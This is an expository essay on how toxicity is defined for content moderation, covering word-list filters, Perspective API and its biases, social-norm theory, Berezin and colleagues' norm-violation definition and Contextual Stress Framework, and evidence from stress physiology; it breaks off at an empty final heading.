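# Defining toxicity as norm violation

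## Word lists, toxicity scores and social norms

Researchers who study online speech use "toxicity" as a general label for speech that moderation aims to limit, such as insults, threats, slurs and harassment. Moderation means deciding which messages a website removes, hides or passes to a human reviewer. Large websites use software for much of this work, and companies that build language models use the same software to clean their training text and grade what their models write.

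A program that detects toxic messages needs a working definition of toxicity. Many programs look for forbidden words, while others learn to estimate how an average reader would rate a message. *On the definition of toxicity in NLP* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2023) responds to the faults of both methods by tying toxicity to social norms, the informal rules by which people in a group expect one another to behave. (NLP is natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers.)

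### Word lists

A word-list filter is a simple program that compares each new message with a moderator's list of forbidden words. If it finds a match, it blocks the message, masks the word or sends the message to a person for review. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports the moderators of independent social networks, suggests running the same check on usernames when people open accounts. It also points to ready-made lists, including one from the picture agency Shutterstock that covers more than 25 languages. The method is cheap, and anyone who can read the list can see why the filter flagged a message.

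Suppose the list contains "damn". A guest writes to the hosts, "Damn, that was a lovely evening, thank you both," and the filter blocks the message. This is a false positive, a harmless message that the filter treats as toxic. Another user writes to a colleague, "You've done remarkably well for someone of your abilities." None of these words is on the list, so the filter lets the insult through, which is a false negative.

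Some false positives come only from crude matching. Programmers call this the "Scunthorpe problem", after the English town whose name contains an obscenity, and IFTAS warns of filters that turn "assistance" into "\*\*\*istance". In May 2020 Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, off the list of trending topics in a week when he dominated the political news. According to a Guardian report reproduced in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*, misspellings such as "#cummnings" got past the filter and trended instead.

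Matching only whole words would have avoided the false positives on "Cummings" and "Scunthorpe", but it can't distinguish "hoe" the garden tool from "hoe" the insult. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes the trouble Facebook's moderators had with the word. A longer list wouldn't catch the remark about the colleague's abilities, because the insult lies in what the sentence implies about the person who receives it. Banning "remarkably" or "abilities" would only produce more false positives.

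### Learned scores

The usual remedy has been to let a program learn from examples. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Jigsaw, a unit of Google, did this with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters marked each comment as toxic or not, with a toxic comment defined as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make you leave a discussion. Jigsaw's engineers then trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, until its output came close to the raters' marks. The trained model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. A website's operator picks a threshold, say 0.7, and hides or reviews comments that score above it.

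In 2017 Jigsaw began offering models of this kind as Perspective API, a free service that other programs could call over the internet. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to judge the output of language models and 29 used it to filter their training text.

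A toxicity score of 0.8 measures neither how severe a comment is nor what share of readers would object to it. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the raters' instructions were looser than the definition. The definition requires a toxic comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but under the instructions either was enough. It is also doubtful that toxic comments drive people away. In one experiment Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time those people spent there. Whether a comment drives people away depends partly on who reads it, since some readers stay to watch a quarrel.

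A model of this kind learns whatever separates the toxic examples from the rest, including accidental patterns in the sample. In Jigsaw's data the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, and early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained identity words and retrained the model. This reduced the bias with almost no loss of general accuracy, but the method works only for words that somebody has already thought to check.

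Dialect was a harder case. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid raters. The raters were more likely to label tweets "offensive" or "abusive" if they were in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them. Models trained on the tweets learned this pattern. One flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

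In a later experiment, the same researchers asked separate groups of workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average was 0.55 among workers who saw only the text. It was 0.44 among workers told about the dialect and also among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and a wish not to seem prejudiced may explain some of the drop. Still, each group rated the same tweets, so the ratings must have depended on something besides the words, and a model that receives only the text has no access to it.

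Better labels alone would not solve this, because researchers did not agree on what they were labelling. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six public datasets and found that equivalent concepts were defined differently enough to make most of the datasets incompatible. Some labels were inconsistent even within one dataset. Jigsaw's own data treated insults, threats and obscenity as kinds of toxicity, yet 301 comments labelled "insult" and 22 labelled "threat" were not labelled "toxic". When Fortuna and colleagues ran Perspective on the six datasets, it did well on general toxicity and poorly on aggression, especially covert aggression. The dataset they used defined covert aggression as an indirect attack, often in insincerely polite language, so Perspective would have given the colleague with the remarkable abilities little more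 help than a word list.

These findings describe the tools of 2019 and 2020. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and will switch the service off on 31 December. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool for this one job. It offers users no help in moving to an alternative. Old results will be hard to check once the service is gone, and Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann's team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text for future comparison.

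General-purpose language models are taking over toxicity labelling, and they too are misled by surface wording, in their case second-person words. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowd raters had already judged. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". All seven language models in the study made the same kind of mistake. Here, too, the standard of correctness was the majority vote of raters who saw each comment without the one it answered, so even a model that matched them perfectly would be reproducing judgements made out of context.

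### What a social norm is

What the workers in the dialect experiment gained was some idea of who was talking, and so of which rules of speech might apply. Rules of this sort have a literature of their own. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an exact definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet these conditions:

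- They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of a certain type.
- They expect enough other people to follow it in those situations.
- They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may punish a breach.
- They prefer to follow it on condition that both expectations hold.

Some people do not need the threat of punishment in the third condition, because they accept that others are entitled to expect the behaviour. Any punishment is informal and ranges from gossip to ostracism.

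Ana has joined the accounts department of a haulage firm. She knows that people there don't swear in the weekly budget meeting, and that this rule doesn't apply at the pub. She has sat through enough meetings to expect clean language from the others. She believes they expect it from her too, and that swearing would earn her a cold look or a quiet word afterwards. She refrains because of these expectations, and if the director began cursing at the figures and everyone laughed, she would gladly join in. A colleague who never swears anywhere, out of religious conviction, is following a personal moral rule and would keep to it even if the director swore. The rule against swearing in the meeting is a social norm only if enough people follow it conditionally, as Ana does.

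Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone can gain from restraint. When following a rule is against nobody's interests, as with driving on the right, she calls it a convention, and she includes rules of etiquette in this category. A rule against swearing could be either. If Ana merely wants to fit in, the rule is close to etiquette. It becomes a social norm in Bicchieri's sense when someone can gain by breaking it. For example, a manager might win arguments in a meeting by cursing at subordinates, but the meeting would achieve nothing if everyone did the same.

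Her definition also ties a norm to a population. The drivers in the firm's loading bay may swear all day without breaking their own rules, but the same driver may have to speak carefully upstairs. A norm also doesn't always show in what people do. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people whom Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. They mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help, because they would have had to return the favour. An observer who counted favours would have seen few and might have concluded that the Ik had no rule about repaying them.

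*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), which reports research on littering, drew a simpler distinction between descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, and injunctive norms, which concern what most people approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict. For example, half the staff at Ana's firm might swear in meetings while nearly everyone thinks the swearing should stop. If Ana goes by what she hears, she will swear too, and her colleagues will think less of her.

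A definition of toxicity should rest on injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. Someone who answered every question in the budget meeting in rhyme would be doing what nobody else does, but might even be popular for it. People can also be wrong about what others disapprove of. Bicchieri describes norms that most people privately dislike but still obey because each believes the others support them. If everyone in accounts secretly finds the ban on swearing silly, Ana could break it and upset nobody. A definition that counted every breach as toxic would include hers, so the new proposal requires an effect on people as well as a broken norm.

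According to Berezin and colleagues' norm-violation account, speech is toxic when it causes stress by breaking the norms that people accept for the exchange in which it occurs. "This damn projector" breaks the rule in Ana's meeting but not in the loading bay, yet a word list, or a model that sees only the text, must produce the same result in both places. The compliment about someone's abilities contains no words that a list would flag, but it breaks a rule against belittling colleagues that probably holds in both places.

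## The definition and its formal version

Berezin and colleagues argued for their definition in 2023 from the purposes of moderation and norms. They revised the account in 2025, and in 2026 they published a formal version, the Contextual Stress Framework, which scores a message separately for each audience that receives it. The formal version handles some awkward cases better than the original definition, but its results depend on choices that measurement cannot settle, such as whose reaction should count most.

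### The argument of 2023

The argument has four steps:

1. Toxicity detection exists mainly to save people from stress.
2. Societies make norms to prevent what causes people stress.
3. People feel stress when someone breaks those norms.
4. Therefore toxicity causes stress "by contradiction of accepted morality and norms of communication".

Berezin and colleagues begin by reasoning that a program can learn only if its makers give it a quantity or category to predict, such as a sum of money or the species of an animal. Without a clear target, nobody can tell a good model from a bad one, and the description "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" is too unclear to serve as a target. They argue that stress provides a clear target because it causes changes in the body that instruments can measure. Insults cause stress by threatening a person's reputation, and they also stress witnesses by revealing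 that an aggressor is nearby.

A moderator could reject a stipulation of this kind, even though no experiment could refute it. Jigsaw's definition had a different purpose, to keep people in the discussion, and a website might also remove a message to prevent violence. Suppose someone posts a stranger's address in a closed group and urges the members to go there. The stranger never sees the post and the members enjoy it, so it has not yet caused anyone stress, but a moderator still has good reason to delete it.

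The claim that societies make norms to prevent stress is about how norms originated, so evidence can count against it. Berezin and colleagues cite *The dynamic nature of social norms* (van Kleef, Gelfand and Jetten, 2019), but that paper describes norms as a way to clarify expectations and help people coordinate. A rule about who speaks next in a meeting can do both even if no one ever found interruptions stressful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), norms are the unplanned result of people's interactions, and even when a norm serves a goal, that is usually not why it emerged.

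A theory by the sociologist James Coleman, which the encyclopedia summarises, comes closer to supporting the argument. Coleman held that norms emerge when an activity affects other people and the person doing it suffers none of the harm. Insults fit this description well, because they satisfy the speaker and cause stress only for the listener, until other people punish the speaker with disapproval. Critics of such theories reply that a norm's existence doesn't show that it serves a useful purpose. They point to harmful norms, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities.

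Harmful norms are a problem for the definition as well as for the history. In a village council where women keep silent by custom, a woman who speaks up breaks an accepted norm, and some of the men might find this stressful. If norms existed to prevent stress, her breach would be some evidence that she had done a kind of damage the village had good reason to prevent. But if norms exist for many reasons, the men's stress shows only that they preferred her silent.

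The claim that people feel stress at a breach is also empirical, and it doesn't specify which people. In *Redefining Toxicity* (2025), their revision of the account, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi cite a study by Vaswani, Esses and colleagues, *Cultural Differences in Fear of Negative Evaluation After Social Norm Transgressions* (2022), which measured distress in people who had broken a norm themselves. A definition of toxicity needs evidence about the people on the receiving end. Van Kleef, Wanders and colleagues found in *The social dynamics of breaking the rules* (2015) that observers of a breach most often report anger and blame, and less often anxiety or fear. "Stress" must therefore be broad enough to include anger.

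Even if all these claims were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They support the inference that breaking a norm causes stress, but the definition needs something closer to the reverse, that the stress moderators should prevent comes from broken norms. Berezin and colleagues' own explanation of how words affect people allows for other causes. They write that a listener reacts to a word partly because of what speakers usually intend by it, but also because of the nature of the thing it refers to. The word "tumour" is upsetting because tumours are upsetting, and no norm forbids using it.

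Closing the gap requires stipulating that moderators should address only stress that comes from norm violations. This is reasonable, since few people want a website to delete flood warnings for frightening residents, but it turns the conclusion into a proposal about how to use the word "toxic". Such a proposal can be useful without being provable, and we can judge it by how it sorts cases. Treating the conclusion as a proposal also makes the doubtful history of norms less damaging than it looks. Breaking a rule against mocking a colleague's stammer could still hurt even if the rule arose by accident.

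### From accepted norms to perceived breaches

The 2023 paper defines toxicity as the characteristic of "causing stress by contradiction of accepted morality and norms of interaction", given the situation and the surrounding conversation. Its definition of toxic speech is the same, except that "communication" replaces "interaction".

Including morality in the definition allows it to cover posts that are courteous but morally objectionable. Suppose a user on a forum with strict rules of courtesy argues politely that the state should expel a minority. The post follows every rule the forum has about how to address other people, so it can count as toxic only if the argument violates accepted morality or the forum also has norms about what its members may propose. If the definition covered only rules about manner, an obscene reply to the post would count as toxic but the post itself would not.

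"Accepted" refers to a fact about a group. To find out what a group accepts, Berezin and colleagues suggest a method that the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised. Participants read about a situation in which somebody must choose between several actions, and they rate how socially appropriate each action is. They earn money when their rating matches the one that most other participants gave. This gives them a reason to report what they think the group believes, whatever their private opinion. The method therefore suits Bicchieri's account, in which norms depend mainly on people's beliefs about one another's expectations.

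In 2023 Berezin and colleagues presented their definition as objective. They pointed out that stress raises levels of hormones such as cortisol and alters heart rate, breathing and pupil size, and reported that combining such measurements can identify stress with more than 90% accuracy. An outsider can also investigate which norms are accepted. The 2025 revision still had "An Objective and Context-Aware Approach" in its subtitle, but by then Berezin and colleagues were calling toxicity a "socially emergent stress signal" and criticising other researchers' models for treating it as a property of the text alone.

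In the 2026 version, toxicity depends on whether an audience perceives a breach. Suppose a new clerk in Ana's accounts department comes from an office where everyone addressed the director by surname. Ana writes "Thanks, Tom" to the director in an email to the whole department, and the clerk is upset because he takes this as an insult to the director. Nobody else at the haulage firm has this rule. Ana's email isn't toxic under the 2023 definition, because it broke no norm that people there accept, but under the 2026 definition it is toxic to some degree, though only for the clerk.

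The change can also lower a score. Older drivers in a loading bay mock an apprentice every day, although they know the firm has a rule against belittling colleagues. The apprentice sleeps badly because of the mockery but believes that this is how people learn the trade and that no one has broken a rule. The 2023 definition can count the drivers' remarks as toxic because they break an accepted norm and cause stress. Under the 2026 definition, their toxicity for the apprentice is zero. This is a loss, because moderation should also protect people who have learned to regard mistreatment as normal.

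The claim to objectivity also becomes much narrower. It can still be a fact that a particular reader perceived a breach and felt stress, but there is no longer a single fact about whether a message is toxic. A heart monitor can't detect a perceived breach, so researchers have to ask readers about it or infer it from their behaviour. In 2023 Berezin and colleagues complained that Jigsaw's definition relied on "highly subjective cultural terms", yet half of their own measure is now a subjective judgement. Their measure still has an advantage over Jigsaw's scores, because it ties each judgement to a stated audience instead of an average reader who may not exist.

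### The Contextual Stress Framework

The framework starts from an event, written e_a = (x, C, a). Here x is the act, usually a message, and C is its context. The audience unit, a, is the reader, subgroup or community whose reaction one wants to estimate. If three people read the same message, there are three events to score.

One of Berezin and colleagues' examples is a flirtatious joke that the recipient doesn't welcome. Suppose Marek, a driver, addresses such a joke to Ana in the firm's group chat, where a friend of his and another clerk also read it. The joke is x. Its context, C, includes whatever might affect how people take it, such as the messages just before it, the chat's work purpose, and whether Ana has already asked Marek to stop. The framework divides context more finely than the 2023 definition, which mentioned only situational and verbal context.

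For each event one then estimates two quantities, which run from 0 to 1 in this example. The first, ν (the Greek letter nu), is how strongly the audience perceives the act as breaking a norm. The other, σ (sigma), is how much stress the audience feels. A function g combines the two into a toxicity score for that audience, τ (tau):

τ(e_a) = g(ν(e_a), σ(e_a))

Many functions could serve as g, but all must satisfy g(0, s) = g(v, 0) = 0. This means the score is zero if the audience perceives no breach or feels no stress, however high the other value is. Berezin and colleagues give two examples, the product of ν and σ and the smaller of the two. An ordinary average would not work, because extreme stress with no perceived breach would still produce a score of 0.5.

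Here are some invented figures for Marek's joke:

| Audience unit | Perceived breach (ν) | Stress (σ) | Score by product | Score by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek's friend | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Ana, the target | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| The other clerk, a bystander | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

If a moderator wants one figure for the whole audience, the framework takes a weighted sum of the separate scores, T = Σ w_a τ(e_a), where w_a is the weight the moderator gives to audience a. If Ana, the friend and the clerk each get a weight of one third, T is about 0.30 with the product and 0.38 with the minimum. A moderator who thinks the target's reaction matters most might give Ana a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, which raises T to about 0.47 with the product and 0.55 with the minimum. The joke and everyone's reaction to it are the same in all four calculations, but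 a website that hid messages scoring above 0.35 would leave the joke up only if it used equal weights and the product.

Adjusting the threshold to suit the function doesn't fully solve this. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than their minimum, but the two functions can also rank messages differently. In the bystander's reaction to the joke, ν is 0.6 and σ is 0.3. Suppose that both are 0.4 in a reaction to another remark. The product is 0.18 for the joke and 0.16 for the remark, which makes the joke more toxic. The minimum is 0.3 for the joke and 0.4 for the remark, which makes the remark more toxic. The condition on g doesn't favour either ranking. Choosing between them requires knowing whether a graver breach makes a message more toxic when the stress stays the same.

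Equal weights also let a large audience outweigh the target. If the chat had a hundred members, and everyone except Ana reacted as Marek's friend did, the equally weighted product would be about 0.01. Most people would think the joke no better for Ana just because 98 more colleagues had read it without minding. Giving the target a large fixed weight avoids this result, but then somebody has to decide who the target is, which is easy when Marek names Ana but much harder when a post insults everyone from a particular town.

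The 2023 definition requires speech to cause stress by breaking norms, while the condition on g requires only that a perceived breach and stress are both present. Suppose the director tells the budget meeting, "The damn depot is closing, and half of you are out of work." The staff might rate the swearing as a mild breach, say 0.3, and their stress at 0.9. The score is the product, 0.27. Nearly all the stress comes from the news, but without the word "damn" there would be no breach and the score would be zero.

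Restricting σ to the stress that the breach itself causes would fix the director's case, where σ would then be very small. But σ would also be zero whenever no breach was perceived, so it would already measure what the 2023 definition describes, and multiplying it by ν would count the breach twice. This narrower σ would also be very hard to measure, because a heart monitor responds to all of a person's stress and can't separate the stress of hearing "damn" from the stress of losing a job.

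Results also depend on the size of the audience unit. The framework allows a community to be a single unit, with one value of ν and one of σ. If a researcher treats the three readers of Marek's joke as one unit and averages their reactions, ν is about 0.53 and σ about 0.38, and the product is 0.20 instead of 0.30. The gap can be wider. Suppose half the people in the budget meeting already have new jobs, so they notice the swearing but feel no stress, while the rest are too frightened about money to notice it. Every individual then scores zero, because nobody both perceives a breach and feels stress. But both averages for the whole meeting are above zero, so the group would get a positive toxicity score for a sentence that was toxic for none of its members.

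Researchers could avoid this by scoring individuals first and then combining the scores, but they seldom have separate data on each reader's perceptions and stress. In 2023 Berezin and colleagues proposed inferring the gravity of the breach from other people's negative reactions, and then inferring the stress from that gravity. They later turned this idea into a measure called PONOS, the share of replies to a message that are negative. However, if ν and σ both come from the same replies, they will rise and fall together, and researchers can't use the framework to distinguish a breach without stress from stress without a breach.

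### Breach without stress and stress without breach

The condition on g is meant to separate these cases from toxic speech. Most messages people write to each other involve neither a perceived breach nor stress, and they would not be toxic under any definition. Marek's joke involves both, since Ana perceives a breach and the joke upsets her. Cases with only one of the two are more informative about the definition.

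Bad news is the standard example of stress without a breach. A doctor who tells a patient gently and in private that a tumour has spread may cause more stress than any insult could. The patient perceives no breach, so ν and the score are both zero. This agrees with ordinary judgement and is an advantage over any definition based on distress alone. If the doctor shouts the same news across a crowded waiting room, the patient may well perceive a breach, and the score can rise.

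Berezin and colleagues' example of a breach that causes no stress is an insult in a language the reader doesn't know. The insult breaks the rules of the speaker's own community, so in the 2023 terms it is a broken norm without stress. In the 2026 terms, however, a reader who doesn't know that the words are an insult perceives no breach either, so both ν and σ are zero. A colleague who understands the language could give the same message a high score. If the colleague then translates it, the reader's context changes, and the reader's score can change with it. A toxicity score in this framework therefore describes a reaction in particular circumstances, and later events can make it out of date.

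The description "breach without stress" fits better when somebody understands an insult and doesn't mind it. Suppose Joyce has answered a haulage firm's complaints line for twenty years. A caller tells her that she is worthless and too stupid for any other job. Joyce knows that this breaks the rules of decent conversation and would put ν at 0.9, but her pulse hardly changes, so σ is 0.02 and the product is 0.018. If a trainee had taken the call, with the same ν but σ at 0.8, the product would have been 0.72.

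It is odd that, under this definition, the caller's words are scarcely toxic when they reach Joyce. In ordinary speech, insulting someone is different from upsetting them, so Joyce can truthfully say that the caller insulted her and that it didn't bother her. The result is odder still when earlier abuse has hardened the person being insulted. If a group of users insults the same person every day until he no longer cares, each insult can score lower than the one before, although the users are behaving as badly as ever.

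Part of the oddity disappears if toxicity strictly measures effect. The same amount of alcohol affects a regular drinker less than a first-time drinker, and nobody finds this paradoxical. Likewise, a low score for Joyce means only that this call did her little harm of one particular kind. The framework can also include other audience units. If a trainee was listening in, the trainee's score shows that the words could cause a great deal of stress. This works for public posts, which usually have many readers, but often not for phone calls or private messages, where the hardened person may be the only listener or reader.

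Another option is to define speech as toxic if it would cause stress in a typical member of the audience, even if it causes none in the person who receives it. The 2023 phrase "characteristic of causing stress" allows this reading, which would restore a high score for the call to Joyce. But it would also replace Joyce with an average listener, as Jigsaw's scores did. That caused so much trouble there because the typical listener may not share the dialect, history or sensitivities of the person on the phone. The definition would also have to specify whose reactions count as typical. The alternative is to use each recipient's real reactions and accept low scores when the recipient is hardened.

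### Measurement and enforcement

In 2023 Berezin and colleagues argued for their definition partly from judgements about whom "we" should and should not ban. The 2026 framework separates measurement from enforcement. A score estimates how an audience perceives an act and how much stress the audience feels. Deciding whether to remove the message, attach a warning or do nothing is a further step, and it can depend on considerations that the score leaves out, such as freedom of speech or the risk of violence.

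This separation makes several of the earlier cases less troubling. The post that gives out a stranger's address may score zero, but a moderator can still delete it because it is dangerous. The firm can block the man for insulting Joyce without having to show that he upset her. The woman who speaks up in the village council may get a high score among the men who wanted her silent. A moderator can accept that score as an accurate measure of their reaction and still protect her right to speak.

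The separation can cause misunderstanding, because people use "toxic" for speech that moderation aims to limit, and the 2023 argument began from that aim. Listeners who hear the woman's speech called toxic will naturally take this as a reason to restrict it. If her toxicity score gives nobody a reason to restrict her, it measures something other than what most people mean by toxicity. A label such as "stress at perceived breaches" would be clumsier but would cause less misunderstanding.

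Some policy questions also arise during measurement. The weights in T reflect a judgment about whose stress matters, and no experiment could show that Ana's weight should be 0.6 rather than one third. In the village, a moderator could make the woman's score high or low by giving more weight to the men or to the other women. Publishing each person's score separately avoids the choice of weights. For Marek's joke, a moderator would learn much more from the separate scores, which are 0.005 for his friend, 0.72 for Ana and 0.18 for the other clerk, than from the weighted score of 0.47.

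## Does breaking a norm cause stress?

The scores are useful only if perceived breaches cause stress, whatever weights a moderator gives to Ana, the clerk and Marek's friend. Psychologists have measured people's responses to insults, swear words, public judgement and exclusion from a game. Some of these experiences are clearly stressful, but showing that a broken norm is the reason is much harder. An insult usually breaks a rule, has a hostile meaning and threatens the listener's standing. An experiment that introduces all three at once can't show which of them cause the stress.

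### From expectation to stress

In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, the 2026 paper that introduced the Contextual Stress Framework, Berezin and colleagues describe how words can lead to stress. An utterance violates a listener's expectations about how people will speak, the listener judges, or appraises, it as a threat, and the listener's body responds. The idea of appraisal comes from the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who argued that people feel stress when they think an event threatens their goals, values or social standing.

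Suppose a manager interrupts Ana in the budget meeting to ask, "Did you even check these figures?" Ana expected courtesy. She fears that her colleagues now think she is careless, and her heart beats faster. If she had already resigned to join another firm, she might notice the same rudeness and feel almost nothing, because she would have less to lose.

Norms have no special role in Lazarus's theory. He held that an encounter can cause stress only if it threatens something the person is committed to. Breaking a norm may often do this, since rudeness suggests that the speaker doesn't respect the listener, but bad news delivered politely can threaten a goal just as well.

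The word "expectation" is also ambiguous, because people can expect something by predicting it or by feeling entitled to it. If Marek has sent Ana an unwelcome joke every day for a month, she predicts another one tomorrow, but that joke will still violate what she feels entitled to. An unexpected compliment from the director goes against her predictions without violating what she feels entitled to. Berezin and colleagues appeal to theories in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and failed predictions can trigger stress. Those theories would explain a reaction to surprise, but not Ana's stress at the thirtieth joke, which she predicted.

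### What the instruments measure

Cortisol is a hormone that helps the body release stored energy. When the brain detects a threat, a region called the hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol into the blood. Researchers can measure it in blood or saliva. Cortisol peaks 21 to 40 minutes after a stressor begins, so researchers couldn't tell from a high reading after Ana's meeting which remark was responsible. Prolonged exercise also raises cortisol, and the level falls naturally during the morning.

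Skin conductance measures how easily a weak electric current passes through the skin, usually on the fingers. Sweat improves conduction, and people sweat slightly more within seconds when their bodies prepare for action. Researchers can therefore link a change to a single word, but they can't tell whether the person is frightened or delighted. Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. It tends to fall under stress, but it also changes with breathing, exercise and age.

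Electroencephalography, or EEG, records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. By averaging the recordings that follow many similar words, researchers can pick out small waves that occur within a second of reading or hearing them:

- The P2 wave appears after about 200 milliseconds and grows when something emotional or unexpected captures attention.
- The N400 wave appears after about 400 milliseconds and reflects difficulty in processing a word's meaning.
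- The late positive potential usually begins after 300 milliseconds or more and reflects longer processing of things that matter to the person.
- The P3 wave, as *Loss of control as a violation of expectations* (2019) explains, is larger the less probable an event seemed to the person.

The P3 could help show whether a listener expected a remark. None of these waves measures stress, since good news can also capture attention and seem improbable.

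Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that a person's stress may coincide with a message without resulting from it, a problem that even a perfect measure of stress would not solve. Their σ therefore counts only the stress that comes from the audience's interpretation of the message, which excludes stress from a noisy office but not stress from bad news.

### Public judgement

The best evidence about cortisol comes from *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses* (Dickerson and Kemeny, 2004), which combined the results of 208 laboratory studies. Dickerson and Kemeny proposed that the strongest trigger is a threat to the "social self", meaning a person's esteem and status in the eyes of others, especially when the person can't control the outcome. Researchers had often assumed that anything unpleasant would raise cortisol.

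They compared passive tasks, such as watching a film, with tasks in which people had to perform. Some performances took place under social-evaluative threat, for example in front of an audience that could judge the participants. Some were uncontrollable, meaning participants couldn't succeed however hard they tried, perhaps because the time limit was too short. The table gives the average change in cortisol in standard deviations, so that studies can be compared.

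| Type of task | Average change in cortisol |
|---|---|
| Passive task | −0.07 |
| Performance with neither threat | −0.08 |
| Uncontrollable performance | 0.32 |
| Performance that others could judge | 0.35 |
| Uncontrollable performance that others could judge | 0.92 |

The first two figures were not reliably different from zero. Procedures meant to induce an emotion did not raise cortisol on average either, although few studies had used them.

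These results support the idea that people find threats to their standing stressful. But a panel breaks no norm by judging a volunteer's speech, because the volunteer agreed to it. If the manager had waited for a pause and said politely that Ana's figures were wrong, her cortisol might have risen as much as it did after the rude question. The results also suggest that someone who reads an insult to a stranger may have no cortisol response, because reading is closer to watching a film than to giving a speech.

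One experiment in the collection came closer to testing whether breaking a norm causes stress. In 1998 Suarez and colleagues gave people a mental task and harassed some of them while they worked. Cortisol fell by 0.07 standard deviations among the 22 people they harassed and by 0.01 among the 23 they did not. Harassment breaks ordinary norms of courtesy, so the norm-violation account would predict a more positive change in the harassed group. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

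### Exclusion and "social pain"

The 2026 paper also relies on research into social pain, the distress of rejection or loss. It cites *Does Rejection Hurt?* (Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams, 2003) as evidence that social threats can activate the body's stress systems in ways similar to physical injury. Eisenberger and colleagues measured brain activity and asked people how distressed they felt, but didn't measure stress hormones.

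The experiment used Cyberball, a computer game in which the participant throws a ball with two other players, who are really a program. According to Scientific American, 13 students took part. During the first brain scan, each student only watched, having been told that a technical fault prevented them from joining in. They played normally during the second scan. In the third, they received seven throws, and then the other players ignored them for about 45 throws.

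Eisenberger and colleagues found that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex was more active during exclusion than during normal play. Earlier studies had linked this region to the unpleasantness of physical pain. Students with larger increases in activity tended to report more distress, with a correlation of up to 0.88. However, a correlation from 13 people is very imprecise, and later studies have cast doubt on what activity in this region means.

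The scan with the supposed technical fault is a rough test of the role of norms. The students believed that the other players couldn't throw them the ball, so nobody was breaking a rule by leaving them out. The same region was still more active than during normal play, so missing the game was apparently enough to produce the response. The researchers didn't ask about distress after this scan, because the question might have exposed the cover story, so the activity may not have been a sign of distress.

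The one difference between the two kinds of exclusion was that a region on the right side of the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control distress, became more active only when the other players chose to leave the student out. Eisenberger and colleagues suggest that people may need to know they have been rejected before they can start to regulate their feelings. Blaming somebody for a breach might be part of this process. But the deliberate exclusion always came last, so the order of the scans could also explain the difference.

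Players of Cyberball probably expect an equal share of the throws, which is close to a norm of fair play. Kawamoto and colleagues (2012), in *Is dorsal anterior cingulate cortex activation in response to social exclusion due to expectancy violation?*, tested whether exclusion matters only because it violates this expectation. They added a condition in which the other players unexpectedly threw the participant the ball too often. The dorsal anterior cingulate responded more to exclusion than to the extra throws. Both conditions departed from equal turns, but only exclusion left the participant worse off, so an unexpected departure from fair play doesn't seem to explain the whole response.

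The larger dispute is over whether the dorsal anterior cingulate has much to do with exclusion. *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network* (Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng, 2021) combined 53 brain-imaging studies of Cyberball, with 1,817 participants in total. It found no reliable activity in the region, and fewer than 15% of the studies had reported a peak there. An earlier meta-analysis had found activity there, but it had looked only at the anterior cingulate. Even reliable activity would be weak evidence of pain, because other research has shown that the region responds to many kinds of mental effort and emotion.

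The regions that did respond consistently included parts of the default network, which is active when people remember their own lives or consider what others are thinking. Participants who suddenly stopped receiving the ball may well have wondered why. People excluded in Cyberball commonly report feeling rejected and distressed, but the claim that social and physical pain share brain mechanisms gives only weak support to a definition of toxicity. The exclusion in these experiments also involved no words.

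### Repeated insults

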